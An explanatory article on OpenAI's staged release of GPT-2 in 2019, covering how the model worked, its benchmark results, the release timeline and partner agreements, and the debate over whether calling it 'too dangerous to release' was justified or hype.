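# OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and the dispute over "too dangerous to release"

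## What GPT-2 was and what OpenAI announced in February 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, which also enables it to write text. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. OpenAI instead released a much smaller version, followed by two larger ones in May and August and the full model in November.

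Researchers began arguing about the decision immediately, and the debate continued after newer models replaced GPT-2. Defenders saw the decision as a low-stakes rehearsal for when a laboratory would have something hazardous, while critics saw it as publicity or a mistake about who benefits when a model stays closed. Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, has since conceded part of the critics' case. In *Our principles*, he called the nervousness over GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with leading the company to its present practice of releasing systems step by step. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people usually use to refer to the episode.

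### How a language model writes

The mathematics is short. A language model treats a text $x$ as a sequence of units $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and writes the probability of the whole as a product:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one unit given everything before it. (In GPT-2 the units are sometimes whole words and sometimes fragments, from a vocabulary of 50,257. "Word" will do for most purposes.)

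To compute those factors, the program needs parameters, which are adjustable numbers. In training, it processes a stretch of real text, compares the probabilities it has computed with the word that actually comes next, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the correct next word. After enough repetitions over enough text, the program predicts the next word well. The trained values of the parameters are called weights.

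OpenAI's researchers gave the full model sample questions with answers, then asked it new ones. When asked who wrote the book on the origin of species, it answered "Charles Darwin" and assigned that answer a probability of 83.4%. When asked which US state forms the western boundary of Montana, it answered "Montana", with a probability of 52.3%.

GPT-2 generates text by sampling. It computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's own report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), defines a few settings that control the draw. Temperature controls the randomness, and when it is close to zero, the model produces the same repetitive text every time. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most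 likely words, and OpenAI used k = 40 for the long samples in its technical paper. Nucleus sampling, which other researchers developed after the February announcement, restricts the draw to the most likely words that together reach a chosen share of the probability, so the number of words varies with the context.

The quality of GPT-2's prose depends partly on who runs the model. Anyone with the weights and a short sampling program can choose the settings, discard bad outputs, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts to change its style or subject. The 2019 dispute was mostly about the weights because people without them would first have to train an equivalent model, which takes data, skill and a good deal of computing power.

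### How OpenAI built it

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper that accompanied the announcement, describes how Radford, Wu and colleagues assembled GPT-2's training data. Most earlier researchers had trained language models on one kind of text, such as news articles, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted more variety, but they found that general scrapes of the web contained many unintelligible pages. They therefore relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter the web, collecting only pages linked from posts with at least 3 karma (the site's tally of votes). This gave them 45 million links. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia articles and anything linked after December 2017, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They called the collection WebText.

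OpenAI trained four models on this dataset with a single objective, predicting the next word. The models were transformers, the type of neural network already used in the best language programs of the day. Their design followed OpenAI's earlier model GPT, from June 2018, with a few modifications. GPT-2 differed mainly in scale, with more than ten times GPT's parameters and more than ten times its training data.

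| Parameters | Label in early documents | Layers | Accuracy on the LAMBADA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 12 | 45.99% |
| 355M | 345M | 24 | 55.48% |
| 774M | 762M | 36 | 60.12% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 48 | 63.24% |

The double labels come from a mistake. OpenAI later noted, beside its published code, that its first parameter counts had been wrong.

The smallest of the four models was equivalent in size to the original GPT, and the second smallest to the largest version of BERT, a Google model from October 2018, so two of the four were no bigger than existing models. Radford and colleagues gave the name "GPT-2" only to the largest. Strictly speaking, then, the small model that OpenAI published in February was not GPT-2, which explains why OpenAI could mention a release in its announcement and also state that it was not releasing the trained model. People soon used the name for all four.

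### What it could do

Researchers at the time usually trained a separate system for each task, on thousands of worked examples. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues argued that a large collection of web pages already contains such examples by accident (for instance, a sentence that quotes some French and then translates it), and that a single model, if big enough, would learn the tasks just by getting better at predicting the pages. They tested this without any task-specific training, a condition called zero-shot.

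The full model set records on seven of eight standard datasets for predicting text. LAMBADA, the test in the table above, measures how often a model correctly predicts the last word of a passage. The passages are chosen so that a human needs at least 50 words or word fragments of context to guess that word. The full model scored 63.24%, compared with the previous record of 59.23% and a human score above 95%.

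That comparison is slightly weaker than it looks. The model's raw score was 52.66%. Many of its wrong answers were sensible continuations that could not have ended the sentence, so the researchers added a filter against very common words, which raised the score by about ten points. The system that held the earlier record had a different aid, since it could choose only among words already in the passage. The steady rise from 46% to 63% as the models grew may be more informative, because it suggested that still larger models would do better. Radford and colleagues also reported that all four models would have improved with more training.

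"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" described the full model's zero-shot performance as "still far from use-able" for practical applications. Its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations from English into French scored slightly worse than word-for-word substitution from a dictionary. The model answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly on a test where the best systems, which could look up information, scored 30 to 50%.

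OpenAI was worried about what GPT-2 could write, but none of these scores measures how well a model writes a fake news story. The evidence for that in February was a set of samples. The best-known sample began with two sentences written by a human, which said that scientists had found a herd of unicorns in an unexplored valley in the Andes and that the unicorns spoke perfect English. GPT-2 continued this as a news report for nine paragraphs. The continuation includes a name for the species ("Ovid's Unicorn"), quotations from an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, and his theory of where the animals came from. It stays on the subject throughout and is still quoting Pérez at the end. But it also gives the unicorns four horns while saying they were named for "their distinctive horn", and it suggests a DNA test to check whether they descend from "a lost alien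 race".

The researchers had picked that sample from ten. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), printed the number of attempts beside each text. A report on the theft of nuclear material from a train in Cincinnati, with a statement by a non-existent energy secretary, came on the first try, while a tirade against recycling took 25. OpenAI admitted that it had also chosen which samples to show, which it called "meta-cherry-picking", but judged the texts not too unrepresentative. It estimated that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and said it could do badly on technical or obscure ones. The usual failures it listed were repetition, abrupt changes of topic, and errors about the physical world, such as fires burning under water.

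The unselected samples that Radford and colleagues printed in an appendix are less flattering. They show the smallest and largest models continuing the same passages. Given the start of an encyclopedia-like article on Muslim Spain, the smallest model placed the Spanish Empire in the 9th century BC. The largest stayed on the Reconquista throughout, but had a "Ferdinand IX" winning the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189. Both texts are nonsense as history, but the second would fool a careless reader, while the first probably would not. OpenAI was reacting roughly to this difference between text that is obviously wrong on a first reading and text that needs checking.

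### What publishing a model normally meant

Before 2019, laboratories that trained a notable language model normally published a paper and the code, and often the weights too. OpenAI did this with GPT in 2018, under a licence that let anyone reuse the material, and Google did it with BERT. The practice was voluntary, and it let others check results and build on them without paying to train the model again. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI included publishing most of its research among the public goods it was committed to providing.

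A release of this kind has several parts. The paper explains the method, and the training code and dataset save others from having to write and collect their own. Anyone with the weights can generate text without the other three. People now call a model "open-weight" when anyone can download its weights. After the last GPT-2 release, OpenAI did not publish another open language model until August 2025, when, as Fortune (2025) reported, it launched one in two sizes.

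### The announcement of 14 February

With the announcement, OpenAI published the technical paper, the 124M model and the code for sampling from it, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the three larger models. OpenAI described this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw gives the people affected time to react before making the details public. The parallel is loose because convincing fake text, unlike a software flaw, has no maintainer who can fix it.

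OpenAI's stated reason was concern that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It named four misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It also named four good uses: writing assistants, better dialogue programs, translation and speech recognition.

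Political groups and others were already using fake accounts and paid staff to run harassment and disinformation campaigns. OpenAI argued that a program that writes passable text would make such campaigns cheaper, as programs for faking images, audio and video had begun to do. It concluded that the public would have to become more sceptical of text found online and that governments should consider tracking the spread and abilities of such systems. It added in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misuse.

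OpenAI quoted a prediction from its own Charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and wrote that GPT-2 might be an early case of this. The quotation is accurate, and it shows that OpenAI already had the idea of withholding work before GPT-2. But the passage is only a forecast, with no test for deciding when a particular model is risky enough to withhold, and it comes directly after the Charter's commitment to publishing.

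OpenAI was less certain about its decision than the announcement's reputation suggests. It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It said it hoped AI researchers would develop norms about publication, as people in biotechnology and cybersecurity had been trying to do for years, and would use GPT-2 as a case study.

OpenAI conceded that "some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". Its paper, already in circulation, gave them the filtering rule for the data, the number of layers and the changes to the network. OpenAI expected that withholding the full model would initially limit how many organisations could publish one like it, and would give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

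### What the announcement left out

Three things that a reader might expect are missing from the text.

OpenAI's February announcement reported no experiments on misuse, such as testing whether GPT-2's news stories fooled readers or running a phishing campaign in a controlled setting. The closest it came was a brief remark that the researchers could fine-tune the model on Amazon reviews and then have it write reviews for a given star rating and product category. This could obviously be used for fraud, but OpenAI presented it as an example of how controllable the model was, without samples or measurements. OpenAI did not describe the review generator as one of the "proofs of concept" it weighed in its decisions until May. The technical paper does not discuss misuse, so in February the case for danger rested entirely on the samples and a few paragraphs of reasoning. Outside partners later ran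 tests with human readers and with extremist propaganda.

OpenAI also did not estimate how likely any of the four misuses was, how much harm it would do, or how much it would add to the harm people could already cause by hand. In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that at the time of the February post OpenAI had been concerned about cheaper disinformation but "unsure about how to best characterize such risks".

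Third, OpenAI gave no condition for ending the restriction. It did not say it would release the full model once detection reached a certain accuracy or a set period passed without abuse, and it named no finding that would make it withhold the model permanently. On this subject, an early version of the notes published with OpenAI's code has only the line "We are still considering release of the larger models." In the announcement, OpenAI committed only to discussing the strategy publicly again in six months.

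The omissions left outsiders unable to check OpenAI's decision. In February 2019, readers could try the small model and read selected samples from the large one, but beyond that they had to decide whether to trust OpenAI. The omissions could be defended on the grounds that this was a first attempt, the field had no established method, and an improvised threshold might have been worse than none.

### From February to November

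The February text also contains no plan for releasing the models in stages. OpenAI added that plan in a May update to the same post, when it adopted two "mechanisms". The first was staged release, which meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with time between releases to study the effects. The second was partnership-based sharing, which meant giving chosen outside researchers a withheld model under a legal agreement. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", which it had made public at most six months earlier.

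In its May update, OpenAI published the 355M model. It reasoned that this model carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the full one, and that many others could by then train something similar. It also released texts generated by all four models, about 250,000 for each combination of model and sampling method, so that researchers without access to the larger models' weights could at least study those models' output. The update included a simple first detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text.

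OpenAI published the promised discussion in August, on schedule, together with the 774M model. For the first time it gave a rough timetable and a condition, saying it planned to publish the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version changed its mind. It did not say how bad the findings or misuse would have to be.

Nothing changed OpenAI's mind, and in November it published the 1.5B model, including the weights, along with a stronger detector. Other groups had by then released larger language models. OpenAI said it completed the sequence partly to give the field a full test case of a staged release. The table follows the timeline that Solaiman and colleagues appended to their report, with a few details from OpenAI's posts.

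| 2019 | Model published | Published with it | Weights still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | Announcement, technical paper, sampling code | 355M, 774M, 1.5B |
| May | 355M | Texts generated by all four models, a portion of WebText, a simple detector, an update to the announcement | 774M and 1.5B (available to chosen partners) |
| August | 774M | Six-month follow-up post, first version of the report, a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse | 1.5B (available to chosen partners) |
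| November | 1.5B | Final post, revised report, updated documentation, a stronger detector | None |

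## The case for holding the model back

Defenders of OpenAI's decision gave three independent reasons for it. They argued that GPT-2 would make deception easier, that a delay would give other people time to prepare, and that researchers should practise caution on a weak model before they had a strong one. OpenAI touched on all three in February 2019 without distinguishing them, and outsiders then developed them.

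### Cheaper deception

The argument about deception is that a program could help campaigns that already pay people to write falsehoods by producing them more cheaply, even if its text were no more convincing.

The fullest version of the case is *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient by Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student. He was replying to Hugh Zhang's call for OpenAI to publish the model. His main worry was astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support for a cause. Previously, organisers of such campaigns could either post near-copies of one message thousands of times, which was cheap but easy to spot, or pay people to write different messages, which was slow and expensive. Zelikman's example was the many fake comments supporting the US communications regulator when it ended net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic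 alike), which were recognisable by their almost identical format. He argued that GPT-2 could let organisers produce varied messages without the expense of hiring writers.

This avoids the most obvious objection to GPT-2, that its longer texts contradict themselves. A comment under a news article runs to two or three sentences, which leaves little room for contradiction. Zelikman thought much the same of fake news, because a story only has to repeat roughly what its headline claims. If he was right, five hundred different short comments on one bill would have illustrated OpenAI's worry better than its nine-paragraph sample about unicorns.

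People learned to distrust photographs once Photoshop existed, so they might learn to distrust text too. Zelikman doubted that the comparison held. Images and video mostly reinforce something that a person has already put into words, whereas speech and writing are how people tell one another nearly everything. He went through the ways in which websites and their users could adapt, and he found a cost in each:

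- Sites could check that every user is a real person, but this threatens anonymity, and by his figure only about 0.1% of Twitter's users had verified accounts. He thought verified but anonymous accounts a likely compromise, though people could sell them.
- Users could listen only to people they already trust, which would formalise echo chambers and could not work on an open forum.
- People could write at greater length than a program can manage. Few want to write an essay in order to leave a comment, and a somewhat better model would probably catch up.

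This argument is weakest on cost. Withholding the full model helps only if that model makes deception noticeably cheaper than the small one already online, and OpenAI had not measured the difference. Someone also still had to read the full model's output and discard much of it. Even in November, Solaiman and colleagues judged it difficult to produce convincing template messages consistently without significant human oversight. The full model would have reduced human labour, but by an unknown amount.

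### Time to prepare

OpenAI admitted from the start that others could rebuild GPT-2, so withholding it could at best gain time. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems, had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models. The day after the announcement, he explained why that time might matter in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). Like OpenAI, he made a comparison with computer security, where an attack that arrives before anyone has had time to prepare is called a zero-day. He was not sure he wanted AI researchers to treat zero-days as acceptable.

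Howard also estimated how long the delay would last. OpenAI had trained its previous model on eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 has about ten times as many parameters. He assumed that OpenAI's faster methods and GPT-2's longer training would cancel out, so training it would take 80 processors a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that to $100,000. A more patient group could buy eight processors and train the model in ten months for around $20,000. He concluded that another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months, which he called "breathing room".

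Howard argued that warnings do not work without a demonstration. He and others had been warning about the misuse of language models for a while, and most people took no notice until they could see the results. On this view, OpenAI had reason to announce the model as well as delay its release, even though it could have gained more time by keeping quiet. But Howard also observed that the hard part of a new technology is often showing that something can be done at all, and an announcement shows this to imitators as well as defenders.

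The delay also depended on OpenAI being first, since withholding GPT-2 would have been pointless if Google had already published an equivalent model. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, quotes a senior OpenAI employee on this point. In January 2019, Google researchers had published a post about a related model that listed writing "realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the normal way and wanted to frame the subject before it did.

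Defenders were less clear about who should do what with the extra months. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that researchers would work on reducing misuse and that the public would become a little more sceptical of what it read. Zelikman wanted lawmakers to act, but he did not believe that they and the AI community would deal with the problem within any particular period. Otherwise, he wrote, he would have supported a fixed delay. He also thought that a promise to publish once better laws existed would sound like a threat, and he preferred a plain refusal. The two best-known defences of the decision therefore supported somewhat different policies, since OpenAI ended up with a nine-month delay while Zelikman was arguing for a restriction with no end date.

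### Practising on a weak model

The third argument can succeed even if GPT-2 was harmless. If some later model is dangerous, laboratories will by then need ways to assess a model before publishing it, to share it safely with outsiders and to find out what competitors are about to release. They will do these things badly at first, so it is better for them to make their mistakes with a model that can do little damage.

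Zelikman made this case under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype". He called GPT-2 a "good toy example" and argued that people should use such cases to develop expectations and guidelines before they meet harder ones. He wanted legislation because he did not expect researchers to regulate themselves, since some organisation will eventually do anything that is profitable and legal. He thought an outright refusal to publish would help bring legislation about by getting people talking in a way that a qualified refusal would not.

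Some of OpenAI's own staff held similar views. The senior employee whom Shevlane interviewed described withholding the model as partly "a symbolic thing". The employee argued that laboratories had to begin changing their publishing habits while doing so still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready five years later, when it would matter. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, gives the technical reason for this confidence in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He recalls that OpenAI was already studying how models improve with size, so its staff anticipated the successors that anyone could build by making GPT-2 larger.

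People who worked on policy found this argument the easiest to accept. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes their reaction as largely positive, even though this work was "not especially risky". In October 2019 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly credited OpenAI with starting a much-needed debate, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. The debate started quickly. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe a dinner in early March, hosted by OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, where guests discussed whether researchers could have their work reviewed before open publication.

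OpenAI made this argument only partly clear in February. It called the decision an experiment, offered it as a case study and wrote that its concerns might grow over time, so a careful reader could piece the argument together. But in both places where OpenAI explained why it was withholding the model, it cited the danger of misuse. It did not write that the exercise would be worthwhile even if GPT-2 proved harmless, or that the decision was partly symbolic. Most readers therefore judged the decision on the claim about deception, for which OpenAI had the least evidence.

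The stated worry could still have been sincere. Shevlane's interviewees describe real alarm inside OpenAI as the samples improved, and people had urged the company not to release such a model before the November 2018 US elections. OpenAI's staff seem to have believed both arguments but published mainly one. That choice was harmful, because people who mistake a fire drill for a real alarm and then find no fire will trust the next alarm less.

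There is also some doubt about how much laboratories can learn from such a rehearsal, because a model that outsiders can rebuild for $100,000 is a poor test of whether a laboratory can hold back one that costs a thousand times as much. Solaiman and colleagues were cautious, expecting the lessons to inform some later decisions but also expecting new models to bring new problems.

### How staged release was meant to work

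In its May update, OpenAI turned these arguments into a procedure. The four models differed mainly in size, so OpenAI could use what it learned from each one to decide whether to publish the next. Shevlane describes this as a feedback loop between the laboratory and the outside world.

In their account of OpenAI's monitoring between releases, Solaiman and colleagues divide possible misusers into three groups by skill and resources. The first had few skills and might be ideologically motivated or merely curious. The second were moderately skilled programmers who could build something malicious, such as a tool for posting spam. The third were well-funded organisations with long-term aims, such as state-backed groups. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns for plans, shared code or documentation. It treated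 public discussion as an early sign of private work. It also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence.

When it published the 355M model in May, OpenAI listed some of the factors that it had considered:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much a human had to contribute to the process
- how likely others were to replicate and publish such a model, and how soon
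- evidence of actual use, together with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
- proofs of concept, such as the program that wrote product reviews
- how strongly people wanted the models for beneficial purposes
- the views of experts and other interested parties

OpenAI attached no weights or thresholds to these factors and admitted that it was still uncertain about some of them, so an outsider could not have used the list to predict its next decision. Unlike the other factors, replication can favour release even as the evidence of danger grows, because withholding a model achieves little if other groups are about to publish an equivalent one.

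The feedback is hard to interpret. If nobody misuses the 124M model, that may be because nobody wants to, or because the model is not good enough to be worth the trouble. OpenAI withheld the larger models because they wrote more coherent text, and in November it repeated that misuse becomes more likely as output becomes more reliable. A few months without observed misuse of a small model is therefore little evidence about a larger one. Monitoring the forums also misses the best-resourced groups, which do not discuss their plans there, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

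Despite these problems, staged release lets a laboratory stop before publishing the full model. This matters because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Each step also adds less risk than releasing the full model at once would have.

### Sharing under contract

OpenAI shared the larger models with four research institutions while withholding them from the public. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believe disinformation written by language models, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors could still recognise the output of fine-tuned versions. Zelikman had also favoured giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract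 for well-defined research.

Partners received the model itself under a legal agreement, access to an interface that returned text but not the weights, or both. OpenAI published a generic version of the agreement for other laboratories to reuse, and Solaiman and colleagues summarise its terms.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Use | Approved research uses only, listed separately for each partner. No commercial use, no passing the model to third parties, and no publishing of derivative works without permission |
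| Reporting | An update every four weeks and a written report at the end |
| Publication | The partner sends OpenAI the manuscript 30 days before submitting it and needs written approval, which OpenAI may refuse only on safety grounds |
| Liability | Unlimited for the partner, significantly limited for OpenAI |
| Ending | Automatic at the end of the evaluation period. Either side may also leave on 30 days' notice |

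OpenAI had good reason to forbid partners to pass the model on and to penalize carelessness, because one leak would have ended the staged release. The limit on OpenAI's veto also protected partners. Under the agreement, OpenAI could not block a paper for being embarrassing or for concluding that GPT-2 was harmless and the staged release unnecessary.

The veto matters more for findings that support OpenAI's claim of danger. A detailed demonstration of how to misuse GPT-2 would be the best evidence for that claim, but also the finding OpenAI could most plausibly suppress on safety grounds. The summary doesn't define "safety" or provide a route of appeal, so the decision would have been OpenAI's. Outsiders checking the claim might have lacked the strongest evidence and had no way to assess the reasons for withholding it.

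The other terms put less direct pressure on partners. OpenAI approved each line of research in advance, received updates on it every four weeks and could end access with a month's notice without alleging a breach. Researchers could still publish unwelcome results but had reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI. Unlimited liability probably also favoured large institutions with lawyers over small groups or individuals.

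The partners did publish findings that weighed against release. The Middlebury researchers reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda, and OpenAI included this finding in its November post. The Cornell researchers published some of their results in *Foreign Affairs*, as OpenAI noted in August. But researchers from Cornell and Middlebury also co-wrote the report in which OpenAI explained why it was releasing the model. They were collaborators who had negotiated terms, so their work is better read as expert advice to OpenAI than as an outside audit.

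OpenAI also had only four partners. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that each agreement took detailed negotiation and that every additional partner made a leak more likely. They suggested vetting researchers once and giving them access to several models on the same terms. A researcher at the University of Washington, which was not a partner, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his team only a demonstration version of one of the middle-sized models, so the team trained its own.

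### What the defenders conceded

None of these defenders claimed that withholding the model would stop the most capable adversaries. Zelikman wrote that governments and large corporations stood to gain the most from such a model and could easily pay for their own, and he expected an equivalent to be online within months. He saw this as a reason for laws on how corporations use and distribute text generators, but admitted that enforcement abroad would be difficult. Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign power spending about $100,000 to expand its existing disinformation campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate resources.

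Given these concessions, the restriction could stop only a fairly narrow group: people who would have misused the full model if they could download it but could not afford or manage to train one. A spammer with some programming skill is one example. Clark has since suggested that OpenAI was not thinking about such people. Its staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, and few organisations resembled OpenAI. Less expert users needed something much easier to operate than a file of weights.

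The restriction also kept the full model from people with no bad intentions. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher whom Zelikman quotes, supported the decision but regretted that hobbyists could not build new applications on the full model. Howard worried that small organisations would have to defend themselves against a technology they could not examine. He thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify and counter it, and that a large community would do this better than a few laboratories.

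Howard set out to give the arguments for release because OpenAI had already given those against it. He wrote that publishing the model would bring malicious use sooner, but withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding of what they faced. He answered "Frankly, I don't know" to the question of whether OpenAI should release it.

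## The charge that the danger claim was hype

Howard was undecided, but he wrote that by the next day the reaction among researchers who work on language was largely negative. Some thought the model was too ordinary to be news, and some thought OpenAI was withholding it only to attract attention. According to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

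Many of these critics attacked the claim that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI had not published that claim.

### How "concerns" became "too dangerous"

OpenAI briefed selected reporters before it announced GPT-2 on 14 February. The Next Web, a technology news site, describes an email to journalists under embargo, a normal practice in which they agree not to publish before a set time. OpenAI also let several outlets try the model, and a run of stories appeared on the day of the announcement.

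One of the calmer news reports was Vincent (2019), *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, in The Verge. Vincent wrote that GPT-2's text was usually easy to recognise as non-human and tended to wander off the subject. Well into the article, he mentioned that OpenAI was withholding the full model, which he took as a sign that it was "treading cautiously".

Other outlets put OpenAI's decision to withhold the model in their headlines. Tom Simonite's report for Wired was headlined "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". The Guardian reported that the generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators", and also ran a column in which Hannah Jane Parkinson told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The embargo ended for every outlet at once, so it makes little sense to credit one with inventing the phrase.

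The wording then became more definite. On 15 February the Independent left out the "may be". Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, reported the danger as the creators' own verdict, although his next sentence says only that they were worried about misuse. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) kept the doubt and put the phrase in quotation marks. Gizmodo's headline attributed the claim to the company, which it identified by its backing from Elon Musk. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) quotes another headline, which described the model as "considered too dangerous to release" without saying by whom. In November, Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) stated as fact that the creators had "initially deemed" it so.

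Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* described "Too Dangerous to Make Public" as Wired's interpretation of what OpenAI had said.

In June 2026, posts online attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and now runs Anthropic. His remarks in The Verge's launch report don't support this. He said that the model wrote something as good as its essay against recycling only "a small fraction of the time", and that it was nowhere near as good at translation as specialised systems. Jack Clark, then the policy director, said that programs like GPT-2 were less mature than the software for faking faces in video, but close enough to justify care. Someone at OpenAI may have used the phrase in conversation with a reporter, but neither The Verge's article nor The Next Web's account of the briefing email quotes it.

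OpenAI defended itself by saying that others had exaggerated. A second Verge article, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (Vincent, 2019), quotes Miles Brundage, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, asking critics "to distinguish what we said from what others said". He wrote that OpenAI had tried to describe both GPT-2's present abilities and the risks of a broader class of systems, but conceded that "we should have been more precise on that distinction".

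The concession matters because the confusion began in OpenAI's own announcement, which cited concerns about "large language models" in general as the reason for withholding one particular model. A reader could fairly conclude that this model was dangerous, since otherwise the general concern would be no reason to withhold it. The Next Web makes a similar complaint about the briefing email, half of which concerned GPT-2 and half the ethics of releasing AI systems. It also reports that OpenAI said it had not meant journalists to think the model was known to be dangerous, only that OpenAI was not completely sure it was safe.

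The headlines left out the uncertainty and the reference to other systems, but they did not invent the link between danger and withholding. *Any response from OpenAI or EA in general*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with the decision but describes OpenAI as having communicated it with an air of "it's too dangerous and powerful to release". The post links to a Reddit thread asking whether to release a model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that beginners practise on.

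### "Nobody showed that it was dangerous"

Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news with AI, made this charge most directly. He told Vincent that the words "too dangerous" had been used without much thought or experiment, and that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving the danger. He argued that people who produce fake news often copy and paste from existing stories, so the quality of the writing rarely holds them back. He added that spam filters use signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity, so a spammer gains little from better prose.

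Rao's examples are useful because they draw attention to what limits a spammer or a propagandist. If the limit is distribution, a better text generator changes little. TechTalks argued more generally that spreading false information takes much more than a good program for writing it. But Rao's examples don't address some of the misuses OpenAI listed. Copying and pasting works for a fake article, but not when hundreds of comments must each look like the work of a different citizen, the case that worried Zelikman.

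The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI for publishing a bullet-point list of risks without "any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment", but left open whether withholding the model was correct. The criticism was fair, since the announcement included no misuse experiment and no estimate of how likely or harmful misuse would be.

Brundage replied that OpenAI had consulted outside experts about the risks and that publishing the full model would be irreversible. In a panel discussion that VentureBeat reported, he and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell said they were not highly confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. OpenAI wanted some confidence that a model was safe before publishing it, rather than the proof of danger that Rao wanted before a laboratory withheld one.

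OpenAI's standard is defensible when a step can't be undone, but applied alone it would block the release of almost any model. No laboratory can take back a model once it is published, and hardly any can show in advance that good uses will outnumber bad ones. The same reasoning would have stopped Google from publishing BERT. OpenAI needed evidence specific to GPT-2 to justify treating it differently, and in February it offered only the samples.

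Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, was the decision's most prominent critic, but she told Vincent that automated spam and misinformation were "a real threat". She also told him that restricting this model would not solve the problem. She called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter because she was angry about closed research and about press attention that she thought the work did not warrant.

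### "It was only a bigger model"

Within days, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a well-known version of this objection, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (Lipton, 2019). It placed GPT-2 in a sequence of similar work. Researchers at the Allen Institute had released the language model ELMo in 2018, Google had followed with BERT, and in December another Google team had used the same type of network to write piano music that stayed coherent for surprisingly long. OpenAI had applied tools that were by then standard to a large new collection of text. Lipton called the results "interesting but not surprising", an advance he expected within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong laboratories. The Next Web suggested that the headlines should have read "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator."

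On a test built from Wikipedia articles, GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 0.8 lower than the previous best. Another researcher tweeted "So it's dangerous now," mocking the idea that such a small improvement could make a model dangerous.

According to Vincent, OpenAI and outside experts agreed that GPT-2 was a brilliant execution of existing methods rather than a breakthrough in itself. OpenAI did claim in its announcement that the text samples were of "unprecedented quality", but that claim was about the model's output. Lipton partly accepted it, as he found the samples more coherent over long stretches than earlier results.

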